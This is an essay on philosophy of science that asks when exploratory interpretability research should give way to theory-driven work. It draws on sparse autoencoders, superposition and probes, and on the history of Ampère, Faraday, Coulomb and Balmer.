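# When should exploration give way to theory in interpretability research?

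## What do "exploratory" and "theory-driven" mean, and what does interpretability study?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Developers specify how a network learns but must find out afterwards what it has learned. Much of this work has been exploratory, meaning that researchers looked inside trained networks, noted regularities, and only then asked which concepts or theories might apply.

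Sciences that begin with exploration do not always stay exploratory. In electrodynamics, exploratory work by Ampère and Faraday in 1820 and 1821 supplied the concepts for decades of theory. When should interpretability make a similar shift, and what would show that it is ready? Part of the field has recently turned towards practical tasks and away from some of its best-known exploratory tools. This could be because the field has matured, because its methods have disappointed, or because of outside pressure. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know what "exploratory" and "theory-driven" mean.

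### Exploratory experimentation

The historian of science Friedrich Steinle gave the first systematic account of exploratory experimentation. *Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) uses the term for experiments that are not driven by a specific theory. Scientists typically do this kind of work when they have no theory of the phenomena, or lack even the concepts needed to form one.

Exploratory experiments can still be highly systematic. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, quote three of Steinle's guidelines: vary a large number of experimental conditions, look for stable empirical rules, and find "appropriate representations" in which to state them. The rules often have an if-then form. Another guideline is to separate the conditions an effect needs from those that only modify it. For example, a flame needs fuel and oxygen, while the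 shape of the wick only alters it. Karaca (2017), in *A case study in experimental exploration*, quotes a 2002 paper in which Steinle says the aim is to find which parameters affect the phenomenon and which of them are essential. Experimenters can then reduce the set-up to the necessary conditions, which makes the rule easy to see. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, counts this step among the main characteristics of Steinle's account.

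Elliott illustrates the guidelines with a 2005 plan for screening nanoparticles for harm to living tissue, published by a group under the toxicologist Gunter Oberdörster. Nanoparticles measure less than about 100 nanometres across. Nobody knew which of their properties best predict harm, so the plan called for measuring size, shape, surface charge, porosity and about ten other properties, and for testing the particles on lungs, skin, liver, heart and other organs. Toxicologists' usual rule, that harm grows roughly with the mass of the dose, seemed to fail for nanoparticles. A smaller mass could do as much harm, or more, if it came as many tiny particles with a larger total surface. Toxicologists needed a quantity other than mass before they could state a good rule.

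Psychologists and statisticians often use "exploratory" in a narrower sense, for any analysis whose hypothesis the researchers formed after seeing the data. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object that this would let a haphazard search for patterns pass as exploration. For them, exploration is a planned study of an unfamiliar domain, in which researchers vary conditions systematically and work in a state of conceptual openness, unsure how far their existing concepts apply. Conceptual openness matters more for the question of when to stop exploring, because it can end, while researchers vary conditions even in mature fields.

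### Concepts, empirical laws and theories

It is easy to misjudge what exploration produces if we call all of it "theory". Steinle (2016) distinguishes concepts, empirical laws, and theories in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, the introduction to his book on Ampère and Faraday. A concept sorts phenomena, as when we classify an effect as electrical or magnetic by its observed characteristics. An empirical law states a regularity among phenomena sorted this way. A theory explains the regularity, often by something hidden.

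Spectral lines are one of his examples. Hot hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few sharp wavelengths, called lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that their wavelengths in nanometres fit the formula 364.6 × n²/(n² − 4), where n is a whole number from 3 upwards. For n = 3 this gives 656.3, the red line, and for n = 4 it gives 486.1, the blue-green one. Balmer's formula is an empirical law, which predicts where further lines will lie but doesn't explain why. Quantum theory explained the lines decades later. In quantum theory, the electron in an atom can have only certain energies, and each visible line marks a drop from the nth energy level to the second. So a field can have a precise law for a generation before it has a theory that explains it. It can also have good concepts before it has any law.

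The main reason to think that exploration comes before theory-driven work is Steinle's argument that researchers need a reliable language to state a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it and judge the result. Where that language is missing, their experiments must help build it. Steinle calls such a phase a formative period, in which experimenters propose concepts, try them out, revise them and drop some. Once the concepts have stabilised, later researchers stop revising them and use them to ask further questions.

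### Theory-driven and task-driven research

In theory-driven research, a stated theory or hypothesis determines which experiments people do and what would count against it. The textbook case is testing a prediction, but in a passage that Karaca quotes, Steinle also includes measuring a numerical parameter and using a theory to guide the search for a new effect. In both of these cases, the researcher knows in advance roughly what to look for and builds the apparatus to find that and little else.

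The boundary between exploratory and theory-driven research is not sharp. *Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) compares two studies of how yeast cells regulate their genes as they divide. In 1981, Lynna Hereford's group had evidence that the cell's output of histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, rises and falls over the cell cycle. To learn how the cell controls this, they measured histone messenger RNA every few minutes. In 1998, Paul Spellman's group used a newer instrument, the DNA microarray, to measure the messenger RNA of virtually every gene at once. From about 400,000 measurements, they identified some 800 genes whose messenger RNA levels varied with the cycle. Two decades of narrower work had found about 100. Spellman's group was exploring in the sense that they had no hypothesis about any particular gene, but they relied on a large body of settled biology about cells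 and genes. Franklin calls such general knowledge theoretical background, and calls a hypothesis about the particular objects under study local theory. This kind of exploration uses theoretical background but not local theory.

Karaca finds exploration even where local theory is strong. In the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists chose which collision data to keep using a procedure that depended on the models they meant to test, but they designed it to allow for a wider range of outcomes. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that an experiment is exploratory because of its context and aims, not anything intrinsic to it. For interpretability, this means we can't determine from the field's instruments alone whether it is exploratory or theory-driven.

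Task-driven research is neither exploratory nor theory-driven. Researchers choose what to do based on a practical problem and how well each method does on it, whether or not a theory exists. For example, an engineer who wants to detect harmful requests to a chatbot might try five methods on the same examples and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. She isn't looking for a general regularity or testing a theory. In interpretability, a downstream task is a practical job on which researchers compare interpretability methods with other methods. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can yet test directly, such as catching deception in a future system.

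Without a third category, task-driven work, every step away from exploration would look like a step towards theory. Researchers may take up task-driven work because exploration has produced concepts that are ready for use, because exploration failed, or because a funder wants results. Task-driven work can also mix with exploration, as in nanotoxicology, where researchers started from a practical worry about safety and studied it by varying conditions broadly. The three modes differ in how researchers decide the next step. In exploratory work they follow an open question about regularities and concepts, in theory-driven work a stated theory, and in task-driven work a score on a task.

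Definitions within the field do not always separate prediction from practical use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals". On that definition a correct prediction and a useful tool both count as understanding, although only the prediction tests a theory. Barez and colleagues separate the aims more sharply. The six research orientations in their survey include ambitious interpretability, which seeks as complete an account of a network's mechanisms as possible, and pragmatic interpretability, whose followers use partial understanding to solve chosen safety problems and judge their work on proxy tasks.

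### What interpretability researchers look at

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Written as a list x, they are a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often thousands in a large language model, so we can speak of directions in that space.

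A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network is taken to represent internally, such as a sentence being in French or a bracket still being open. Researchers dispute the exact definition. The early search for features was exploratory. Barez and colleagues recount how people inspected single neurons by hand and found edge detectors in the first layers of image networks, and neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. In one small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, the circuit used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, whereas a person would carry. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers recognised this strategy only in retrospect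 and would have missed it if they had searched only for human methods.

Single neurons turned out to be poor units for this search because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

A two-neuron example shows how this could work. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0), feature B has direction (0, 1) and feature C has direction (−0.6, −0.8). All three directions have length 1, and the first neuron takes part in both A and C. We read a feature's strength by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only C is present, with strength 2, the activation is (−1.2, −1.6), and the readings are −1.2 for A, −1.6 for B and 2 for C. If we set the negative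 readings to zero, the result is exactly right. If A and C are both present with strength 2, the activation is (0.8, −1.6), and A and C each read 0.8. The readings still show which features are present, but both strengths are far too low. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

Researchers who already have a property in mind can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. They collect inputs with and without the property, then fit weights w and a number b so that the score w·x + b is high when the activations x come from inputs that have it. Such studies were common between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested, for instance, whether a layer's activations contain the length of a sentence or the grammatical roles of its words. A successful probe shows that the information is present,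 but not that the network uses it. For evidence about use, researchers intervene on the activations. For example, they can change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a steering vector v, replacing x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. They often compute v as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones.

Sharkey and colleagues use the term "concept-based interpretability" for this approach, which starts from a concept and looks for the matching component. They contrast it with reverse engineering, which starts by splitting the network into parts and then asks what each part does. This contrast is similar to Steinle's point about language, because researchers need a concept before they can train a probe, while reverse engineering requires a way to find parts they can't yet name.

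### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known tool for that job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It builds on decades of work on sparse coding. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could use it to extract features from models with billions of parameters. In Franklin's comparison, a probe would correspond to Hereford's measurements of one chosen family of genes, and an SAE to Spellman's survey of all genes.

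For an activation x, the SAE computes a code f and from it a reconstruction x′. Training adjusts its numbers to make a loss as small as possible on average:

```
f    = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
x′   = W_d f + b_d
loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)
```

The code f has m entries, usually many more than x has. The encoder weights W_e and the offsets b_e determine which entries are nonzero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is one dictionary direction, and b_d is a fixed starting point for the reconstruction x′. The first term of the loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the entries in f. The ReLU prevents negative entries, so the penalty pushes entries toward zero. Researchers commonly fix the length of the dictionary directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and scaling up W_d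 to match.

For the two-neuron example, let the three directions A, B and C be both the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d. Set every entry of b_e to −0.2, b_d to zero and λ to 0.1.

| Step | Only C, strength 2 | A and C, strength 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| W_e x + b_e | (−1.4, −1.8, 1.8) | (0.6, −1.8, 0.6) |
| Code f | (0, 0, 1.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.6) |
| Reconstruction x′ | (−1.08, −1.44) | (0.24, −0.48) |
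| Squared error | 0.04 | 1.57 |
| λ times the sum of f | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 1.69 |

With C alone, the SAE turns on only the correct entry and nearly reconstructs the activation. With A and C together, it turns on the correct two entries but makes both far too weak, which is the same interference as before.

The two terms of the loss conflict. Suppose only C is on, with true strength 2, and the code gives it strength c. The loss is then (2 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 2 − λ/2. The best strength is 1.95 when λ = 0.1 and 1.5 when λ = 1, so a larger penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. The two neurons could also rebuild the same activation, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, but these add up to 2.8, while C alone needs a strength of 2. The penalty therefore pushes training towards single directions that explain an activation, and the hope behind the method is that these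 directions are features.

Researchers have usually judged SAEs by two quantities that correspond to the two terms. The first, reconstruction error, measures how far x′ is from x. Researchers report it as squared error, as the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to capture, or as the damage to the model's predictions when x′ replaces x. The second, sparsity, is mostly measured by L0, the average number of entries of f that are above zero per input. In the table, the count is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. It is easy to improve either quantity by worsening the other, so a fair comparison holds one fixed. For example, of two SAEs with the same L0, the one with the lower error is better.

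Both quantities measure how compactly an SAE reconstructs activations. A dictionary could score well on both even if its entries match nothing the network uses, and neither measures whether the entries help with a downstream task.

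## How did exploration end in electrodynamics?

Steinle built his account of formative periods mainly on the early history of electrodynamics, the study of the forces between electric currents. The same history can be used to test the common lesson that exploration ends once a field's concepts have stabilised and quantitative laws have appeared. The story begins on 21 July 1820, when the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted sent scientists around Europe a four-page Latin brochure reporting his discovery that a wire carrying an electric current turns a nearby compass needle.

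### Why "attraction" and "repulsion" did not describe the effect

Ørsted laid a straight wire above a magnetic needle, parallel to it, and connected the wire to a battery. When the current ran from south to north, the needle's north pole swung west. When he put the wire below the needle, the north pole swung east. Chaib and Assis quote his figures in *Ampère's Electrodynamics*. The needle turned by about 45 degrees when the wire was three-quarters of an inch away, and less when he moved the wire further off or used a weaker battery.

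Physicists were used to forces that pull two bodies together or push them apart along the line between them. Newton's gravitation works like this, and so do the laws that Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had proposed in 1785 for electric charges and magnetic poles. Such a force between wire and needle should have left the needle in the vertical plane containing both. Instead it swung out of the plane, always to a definite side, although nothing in the arrangement seemed to favour west over east. When the physicist François Arago described the report to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 4 September, its members did not believe it, so he repeated the experiment for them a week later.

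Researchers could easily reproduce the effect, but they struggled to describe it. According to *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, they often needed half a page to describe a set-up of only a battery, a wire and a needle, because they had to give the positions of battery and experimenter by the points of the compass. Each description covered only one arrangement. Ørsted offered a rule that the pole above which the negative electricity enters turns west, and the pole below which it enters turns east. But this rule still relies on compass directions and has no meaning for a vertical wire.

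### Ampère, September 1820 to January 1821

André-Marie Ampère, a 45-year-old professor of mathematics who had never done systematic research in physics, started work as soon as he saw Arago's demonstration. In one of his first experiments he placed compass needles above and below the wire and on top of the battery, which was a long trough of metal plates in acid. The needle on the battery turned too. A single rule covered all the needles. If a person lay along the current, facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head, the north pole would always turn to the person's left.

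This rule contains two new concepts. "Left of the current" replaces compass directions, so the rule holds for a wire in any position. The rule also gives the current a direction inside the battery, where it runs from the negative end to the positive end before returning through the wire. Chaib and Assis conclude that Ampère was the first to show that current flows around a closed circuit.

Next, Ampère wound a wire into a flat spiral and found that it attracted or repelled a magnet's pole, depending on the direction of the current. He then replaced the magnet with a second spiral. The spirals attracted each other when their currents ran in the same direction and repelled each other when the currents ran in opposite directions. Assis (2026), in *Ampère's Force Between Current Elements*, calls this the first demonstration of a force between two currents. Ampère got the same result with two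 parallel straight wires, one fixed and one free to swing.

The forces were again attractions and repulsions, but now between currents. Ampère proposed that magnets and the Earth contain currents too, and that all magnetic effects are forces between currents. This also explains why Ørsted's needle turned sideways. If currents circulate around the needle's axis, the needle has to turn across the wire before its nearest currents can run parallel to the current in the wire. Ampère called the study of electricity in motion "electrodynamics" and introduced the word "electrostatic" for the older effects of electricity at rest.

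Steinle dates the formation of these concepts to about three weeks in September 1820, and finds that Ampère had no definite research programme until the end of those weeks. From October he worked differently, trying to measure the forces precisely, drawing conclusions from his failure to do so, and competing with Jean-Baptiste Biot, an established physicist in Paris. In January 1821 Ampère lectured at the Academy and then paused his research for some time.

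Ampère never gave up his central idea that magnetism consists of forces between currents, but he kept revising the concepts around it. In his first papers he confused the strength of a current with the length of the piece of wire, and used a single symbol for both. He separated them only in 1822, when he began to write i ds for a short length ds of wire carrying a current of strength i. He also thought at first that large currents ran through the whole body of a magnet. The physicist Augustin Fresnel suggested that they circulate around each molecule instead. Hofmann (1987), in *Ampère's Invention of Equilibrium Apparatus*, notes that Ampère raised Fresnel's idea in January 1821 only as a possibility, because he had no experimental evidence for it.

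### Was Ampère exploring?

Historians disagree about how exploratory Ampère's work was. Steinle claims that earlier studies missed his exploratory phase completely, partly because the sources are hard to use and partly because Ampère later described his work differently. The title of Ampère's best-known book (1826) describes his theory as "uniquely deduced from experience". Steinle found manuscripts from the first weeks of Ampère's work and concludes that Ampère at first worked much as Faraday did a year later, though for a shorter time.

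Chaib and Assis put the events of the same weeks in a different order. In their account, Ampère first assumed that there are currents in magnets and in the Earth, then predicted from this that two wires would act on each other, and then looked for the effect. If they are right, Ampère used the two spirals to test a theory. Hofmann likewise describes Ampère as a "wildly enthusiastic theoretician" whose philosophical views motivated and structured his research. He also describes how Ampère then ran into results he had not planned for, one of which delayed his plan to test a force law in the autumn of 1820.

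Hofmann's later view is more compatible with Steinle's. In *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, Hofmann (2026) lists exploratory experiments as one cause of Ampère's success, together with his metaphysics and his distance from the dominant school of French physics. Ampère had argued for years that mathematical relations between phenomena tell us about a reality behind them, and he needed a successful scientific theory to support this claim, so he had a reason to look for a mathematical law before he had done any experiments. Hofmann also thinks luck mattered. He doubts that Ampère would have been able to respond to Ørsted in 1814, when he was in the middle of legal proceedings over his failed marriage, a painful love affair and a campaign for election to the Academy's parent body.

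Part of this disagreement is about dates. Ampère's earliest known attempt at a force formula probably comes from the second half of October 1820, after the three weeks that Steinle calls exploratory, so Ampère could have been exploring in September and testing a theory by November. The harder question is whether he thought of currents in magnets before or after he tried the spirals. Notes written during the work are better evidence on this than papers written afterwards, and this favours Steinle. But even in 1820 Ampère was not open to every concept. In a paper that year he stated his view that an attraction or repulsion can only act along the straight line between two things, and he held this view throughout.

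### Biot and Savart's law

In the same autumn, Biot and Félix Savart measured the force that a current exerts on a magnet. They hung a small magnetised needle near a long vertical wire and timed its swings. A stronger force makes the needle swing faster, and the force is inversely proportional to the square of the time per swing. If a swing takes 1 second at one distance and 1.41 seconds at twice that distance, the force has fallen by half. Biot and Savart found that the force on a magnetic pole is inversely proportional to its distance from the wire and acts at right angles to the line from the pole to the wire.

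Biot and Savart had a quantitative law within months of Ørsted's brochure, and fitted it into concepts Coulomb had already used. Biot supposed that the current magnetises the wire, which then acts on the needle as one magnet acts on another. In a public lecture in April 1821, he explained the attractions Ampère had found between wires in the same way. The pair's law for the long wire is correct, and modern textbooks name a more general formula after them, but physicists no longer think the current magnetises the wire. Biot and Savart could measure the effect accurately without understanding it, because "distance", "force" and "magnetic pole" were enough to state what they measured.

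### Faraday, autumn 1821

Michael Faraday, a self-taught laboratory assistant at the Royal Institution in London, came to the subject a year after Ampère, when he tried to write a survey of what others had published. According to Steinle, Ampère hurried, feared his competitors, had no easy access to equipment and started with only the contents of Ørsted's brochure, while Faraday had the use of one of the best-equipped laboratories of the time and a year of published results.

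Faraday soon discovered electromagnetic rotation. He dipped the lower end of a hanging wire in mercury, so that the wire could move without breaking the circuit, and it circled the pole of a magnet. In the reverse arrangement, the pole of a magnet circled a fixed wire. Both motions continued for as long as the current flowed.

Steinle attaches more importance to the months after this discovery, which most historians had passed over. Faraday continued his experiments in December. He tried to reduce complicated effects to a simple case, which became the rotation, and he put it into a system of classification that he was still working out. The two poles of a needle tend to circle the wire in opposite directions. Because they sit on one rigid needle, the needle can seem to be attracted in one position and repelled in another. Faraday took rotation as basic and derived attraction from it, whereas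 Ampère started with the attraction between currents and had to derive rotation.

Chaib and Assis argue that Biot's hypothesis of a magnetised wire cannot account for continuous rotation. If the wire were an ordinary magnet made of fixed poles, a pole travelling around it would gain no net energy over a full circuit, and friction would soon stop it.

In these four months, according to Steinle, Faraday developed the essential concepts and procedures that shaped all his later work. This is plausible for the idea that rotation is basic and for the method of looking for simple cases. It is less clear for his best-known concept, the line of force, which he developed from 1831 in his work on induction, the production of currents by changing magnetism. Historians have long argued about the origin of his field ideas, and Siegel (2002), reviewing Olivier Darrigol's *Electrodynamics from Ampère to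 Einstein*, complains that such disputes have often generated "more heat than light".

### How Ampère found his force law

Faraday's rotation sent Ampère back to his experiments. He reproduced it, then obtained rotation with the Earth's magnetism alone, and then with nothing but current-carrying wires. By that time he had a formula for the force between two current elements, which are very short pieces of wire carrying a current:

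```
F = (i i′ ds ds′ / rⁿ) · (sin α sin β cos γ + k cos α cos β)
```

The strengths of the two currents are i and i′, the lengths of the elements are ds and ds′, and the distance between the elements is r. The elements make angles α and β with the line joining their midpoints. Each element lies in a plane with that line, and γ is the angle between the two planes. A positive F is an attraction and a negative F a repulsion. The formula has two unknown constants, n and k. Ampère at first assumed that n was 2, as in the laws of Newton and Coulomb, and thought that k was zero. The final version, which Assis and Hofmann both give, has n = 2 and k = −1/2.

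The choice of k matters when the elements lie end to end:

| Position of the two elements | α, β, γ | Bracket if k = 0 | Bracket if k = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, currents in the same direction | 90°, 90°, 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Side by side, currents opposed | 90°, 90°, 180° | −1 | −1 |
| End to end, currents in the same direction | 0°, 0°, any | 0 | −1/2 |
| One along the joining line, one across it | 0°, 90°, any | 0 | 0 |

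Ampère could not measure the force between two current elements directly, because a steady current needs a complete circuit and nobody can isolate a short piece of it. His attempts at precise measurement had also failed. So he placed a movable conductor between two opposing actions and watched whether it moved. If it stayed at rest, the actions were equal, and he did not need to know their size.

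*Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle, 2002) begins with a 1935 passage by the microbiologist Ludwik Fleck about this kind of change. Fleck wrote that experiments in a new field are poorly defined. Once researchers have studied the field extensively, the possible results narrow to whether something exists and perhaps how large it is. Ampère's balance experiments had only two possible results, movement or rest, but he could design them only because he already had the concept of a current element.

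In one of Ampère's equilibrium experiments, a movable wire hung between a straight wire and a wire with many small bends. These two wires carried the same current, and the movable wire stayed still. The bent wire therefore exerted the same force on it as the straight one. This means we can replace a current element by its components in different directions and add up their effects. With this rule and symmetry arguments, Ampère could find how the force depends on the angles, apart from the value of k.

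Chaib and Assis trace the value of k to a mistaken prediction. Ampère expected a certain arrangement of currents to produce continuous rotation, but it did not. In 1822 he reworked his formula to fit this result and obtained k = −1/2. He then calculated that a closed circuit of any shape should push an element of another circuit only at right angles to that element. To test this, he floated a conducting arc on mercury, free to slide along its own curve. When he sent a current through the arc near a closed circuit, it did not slide, as predicted.

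In his 1826 book, Ampère used this successful prediction as a starting point for the derivation. In modern terms, let u stand for cos α, where α is the angle between the element ds′ and the line to a point on the closed circuit. Over each small piece of the circuit, r and u change by dr and du. Apart from the constant factor i i′ ds′, the first line below gives the piece's contribution to the force along ds′, and the second gives the change in ½u²r¹⁻ⁿ over the same piece.

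```
force along ds′:         k u² r⁻ⁿ dr          +  u r¹⁻ⁿ du
change in ½u²r¹⁻ⁿ:       ½(1 − n) u² r⁻ⁿ dr   +  u r¹⁻ⁿ du
```

After a full trip around the circuit, ½u²r¹⁻ⁿ returns to its original value, so its changes add up to zero. The forces along ds′ add up to zero for every shape of circuit only if the two lines are the same, which requires k = (1 − n)/2.

To find n, Ampère used a design with three circular conductors whose sizes and separations increase in the same ratio. The middle circle stays at rest, which means that enlarging two circuits and the distance between them by the same factor m leaves the force unchanged. The longer ds and ds′ multiply the force by m², and the greater distance divides it by mⁿ, so n must be 2, which makes k equal to −1/2. At the end of the book, Ampère admitted that he had not yet built this apparatus.

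His law also implied that two elements of the same straight wire repel each other. This surprised Ampère, so he floated a wire bridge on two troughs of mercury and sent a current through it. The bridge moved away, which he took as confirmation. But in 1845 Hermann Grassmann published a different law, under which two such elements exert no force on each other. The two laws agree about the force that a complete circuit exerts on an element outside it. The balance experiments therefore led to Ampère's formula only because he had assumed that the force acts along the line between the elements. When James Clerk Maxwell later compared four possible formulas, he preferred Ampère's because it alone made the forces that two elements exert on each other equal, opposite and directed along that line.

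### Did the concepts and the laws arrive together?

Electrodynamics had two rival frameworks by the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1846 Wilhelm Weber extended Ampère's theory to induction, using forces that act at a distance between particles of electricity. Faraday explained the same effects by lines of force that act only where they touch matter or each other. His concepts also covered electrochemical decomposition, discharges in thin gases, the magnetic properties of materials and the effect of magnetism on light. They were precise but not mathematical, and most of the few contemporaries who knew of them found them almost unintelligible. This began to change in the late 1850s, when Maxwell started to put them into mathematical form.

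| | Basic concepts | Quantitative law |
|---|---|---|
| Biot and Savart | Taken over from Coulomb | 1820 |
| Ampère | Autumn 1820 | 1822 |
| Faraday | From autumn 1821 | Maxwell, from the late 1850s |

The common lesson fits Ampère best. He formed his concepts first, used them to decide what the law should be about, and had the law within two years. The fit is imperfect, though, because he was still separating current strength from length in the year he completed the formula.

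Biot and Savart's law, which introduced no new concepts, did not mark the end of exploration. Rotation, which their explanation could not accommodate, had not yet been discovered. Settled concepts did not end exploration for Faraday either. He worked for more than thirty years without a law, but his concepts were stable enough to guide his research, and he used them to keep exploring.

The work also depended on researchers being at different stages. Ampère had already moved on to theory when Faraday, who was still exploring, found the rotation. That discovery led Ampère to do the experiments he used to correct his formula.

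Ampère and Faraday started from the same discovery but formed incompatible concepts about a year apart. Isolation does not explain the difference, since Steinle stresses that each knew at least some of the other's work. Their backgrounds explain more of it, as Ampère came from the mathematical physics of Paris and Faraday from a chemical laboratory. Both sets of concepts lasted for decades, and physicists spent much of the second half of the nineteenth century arguing about them. The stability of either set was therefore no evidence that researchers elsewhere would settle on the same concepts.

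An exact law did not settle the matter either. Maxwell called Ampère's formula "the cardinal formula of electro-dynamics" and expected it to remain so. Today's textbooks start instead from Maxwell's equations and Hendrik Lorentz's law for the force on a moving charge, which yield Grassmann's formula but not Ampère's. Assis, who wants Ampère's formula back in the textbooks, reports that it disappeared from them more than a hundred years ago.

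## Do other sciences show the same sequence?

In electrodynamics, Ampère went from his first experiments to a force law in about two years, which was unusually quick. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in his 1961 paper "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" that a field normally needs a great deal of qualitative work, in both experiment and theory, before measurement is very useful. If he is right, collecting numbers before then is mostly a waste of time.

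### Why Kuhn thought measurement should wait

Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* summarises Kuhn's contrast between textbooks and research. Textbooks present measurements as fixed facts that a theory must fit. In research papers, scientists often struggle to make the numbers agree with a theory they do not doubt, and they often can't get good numbers until they know which ones to look for.

*Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, discusses one of Kuhn's examples, the pendulum. The simplest Newtonian treatment assumes a weight of no size on a weightless string that does not stretch, swinging without air resistance. Real pendulums meet none of these conditions, so theory and measurement agree only roughly until physicists reduce the disturbances or correct for them in their calculations. Kuhn joked about a "fifth law of thermodynamics", that no experiment gives quite the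 expected number. Scientists settle for "reasonable agreement", and what counts as reasonable depends on the field. In spectroscopy it meant six to eight matching digits, while in theoretical work on the brightness of stars it often meant being right to within a factor of ten.

A mismatch between numbers is therefore most useful to people who know what to correct. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge compared several measurements of the speed of light. Albert Michelson had found 299,796 kilometres per second with a rotating mirror. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had reported 299,710 in 1907, after measuring the ratio between two units of electric charge. The gap was far larger than the stated errors. Birge reworked the older result and got 299,790, which agreed with Michelson's. Only Maxwell's theory gives a reason to expect a ratio of electrical units to equal the speed of light, so without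 it nobody would have looked for the mistake.

Kuhn also thought that scientists rarely get from measurements to a new law unless they already have some idea of the law. The history of electric charge fits his argument well, but the other histories fit it less well.

### Electric charge, 1733 to 1785

When the Paris chemist Charles Dufay began studying electricity in 1733, experimenters knew many effects that seemed to contradict each other. Rubbed glass attracts gold leaf, for instance, but sometimes repels it. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) uses Dufay as a model of exploratory work. He recorded which materials he could electrify, what made the effect stronger, and how distance changed attraction and repulsion.

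Dufay arrived at a rule that an electrified body attracts things that are not electrified, and repels them once contact has electrified them. As the rule predicted, a gold leaf floated away from a rubbed glass tube after touching it. Dufay expected any other electrified body to repel the leaf too, but it flew towards a rubbed piece of copal, a hard resin. He concluded that there are two electricities, one typical of glass and one of resin. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, Steinle lists this as a formative period, alongside William Gilbert's earlier separation of electrical from magnetic effects.

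The rule lasted, but the explanation for it changed. In the late 1740s Benjamin Franklin explained the same effects with a single electrical fluid that a body could have too much or too little of. Physicists argued for decades about whether there was one electrical fluid or two.

Coulomb's law came 52 years after Dufay's experiments. Coulomb hung a light horizontal rod from a thin wire, with a small ball at one end, and fixed a second ball next to it. When he electrified both balls, the first swung away and twisted the wire until the twist balanced the repulsion. He could push the balls closer together by turning the top of the wire. He had already shown that a wire resists in proportion to the angle of twist, so he could calculate the force from the angle. If the force falls with the square of the distance, halving the distance should quadruple the force.

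| Angle between the balls | Twist Coulomb measured | Twist an inverse-square law predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 36° | 36° | 36° (starting value) |
| 18° | 144° | 144° |
| 8.5° | 575.5° | about 646° |

Coulomb's last reading is about 11 per cent too low for the inverse-square law. He still accepted the law, and had reason to, because Newton's gravitation follows the same rule and Joseph Priestley had proposed it for electricity in 1767. Someone with only these three readings and no prior expectation could have fitted several other formulas to them.

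Kuhn explains the delay by noting that earlier physicists had tried to weigh electrical forces with ordinary balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb's apparatus makes sense to someone who thinks that electricity on one body acts directly on electricity on another, but many earlier physicists thought that vapours streamed from electrified bodies. Kuhn's explanation is plausible, but Coulomb also needed a sensitive balance. He finished his study of twisted wires only in 1784, a year before he used one to measure electrical repulsion, so the long gap may be due as much to the lack of an instrument as to the lack of a concept.

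### Hydrogen's lines, 1885 to 1913

Balmer found his formula for hydrogen's wavelengths by working from four visible lines that Anders Ångström had measured precisely. The formula multiplies a constant, 364.56 nanometres, by n²/(n² − 4). For n = 5 it gives 434.0 nanometres, and Ångström had measured 434.01. All four lines fitted to within about one part in 40,000, although Balmer had only one constant to adjust. He also calculated a fifth line, at 397.0 nanometres, without knowing that others had already observed it. A colleague then told him of further lines that astronomers had found in the light of white stars, and the formula fitted these reasonably well too.

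Balmer went straight from numbers to a law, which Kuhn thought was rare, without a theory of what produced the spectral lines. But he relied on concepts from neighbouring fields, including wavelength, which came from the wave theory of light. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had also shown that each chemical element has its own lines, so it made sense to look for a pattern in hydrogen alone. Biot and Savart also had a correct law early because they could state it in Coulomb's terms. These cases support a weaker version of Kuhn's claim, that useful measurement needs concepts for stating the results but does not always need a theory that explains them.

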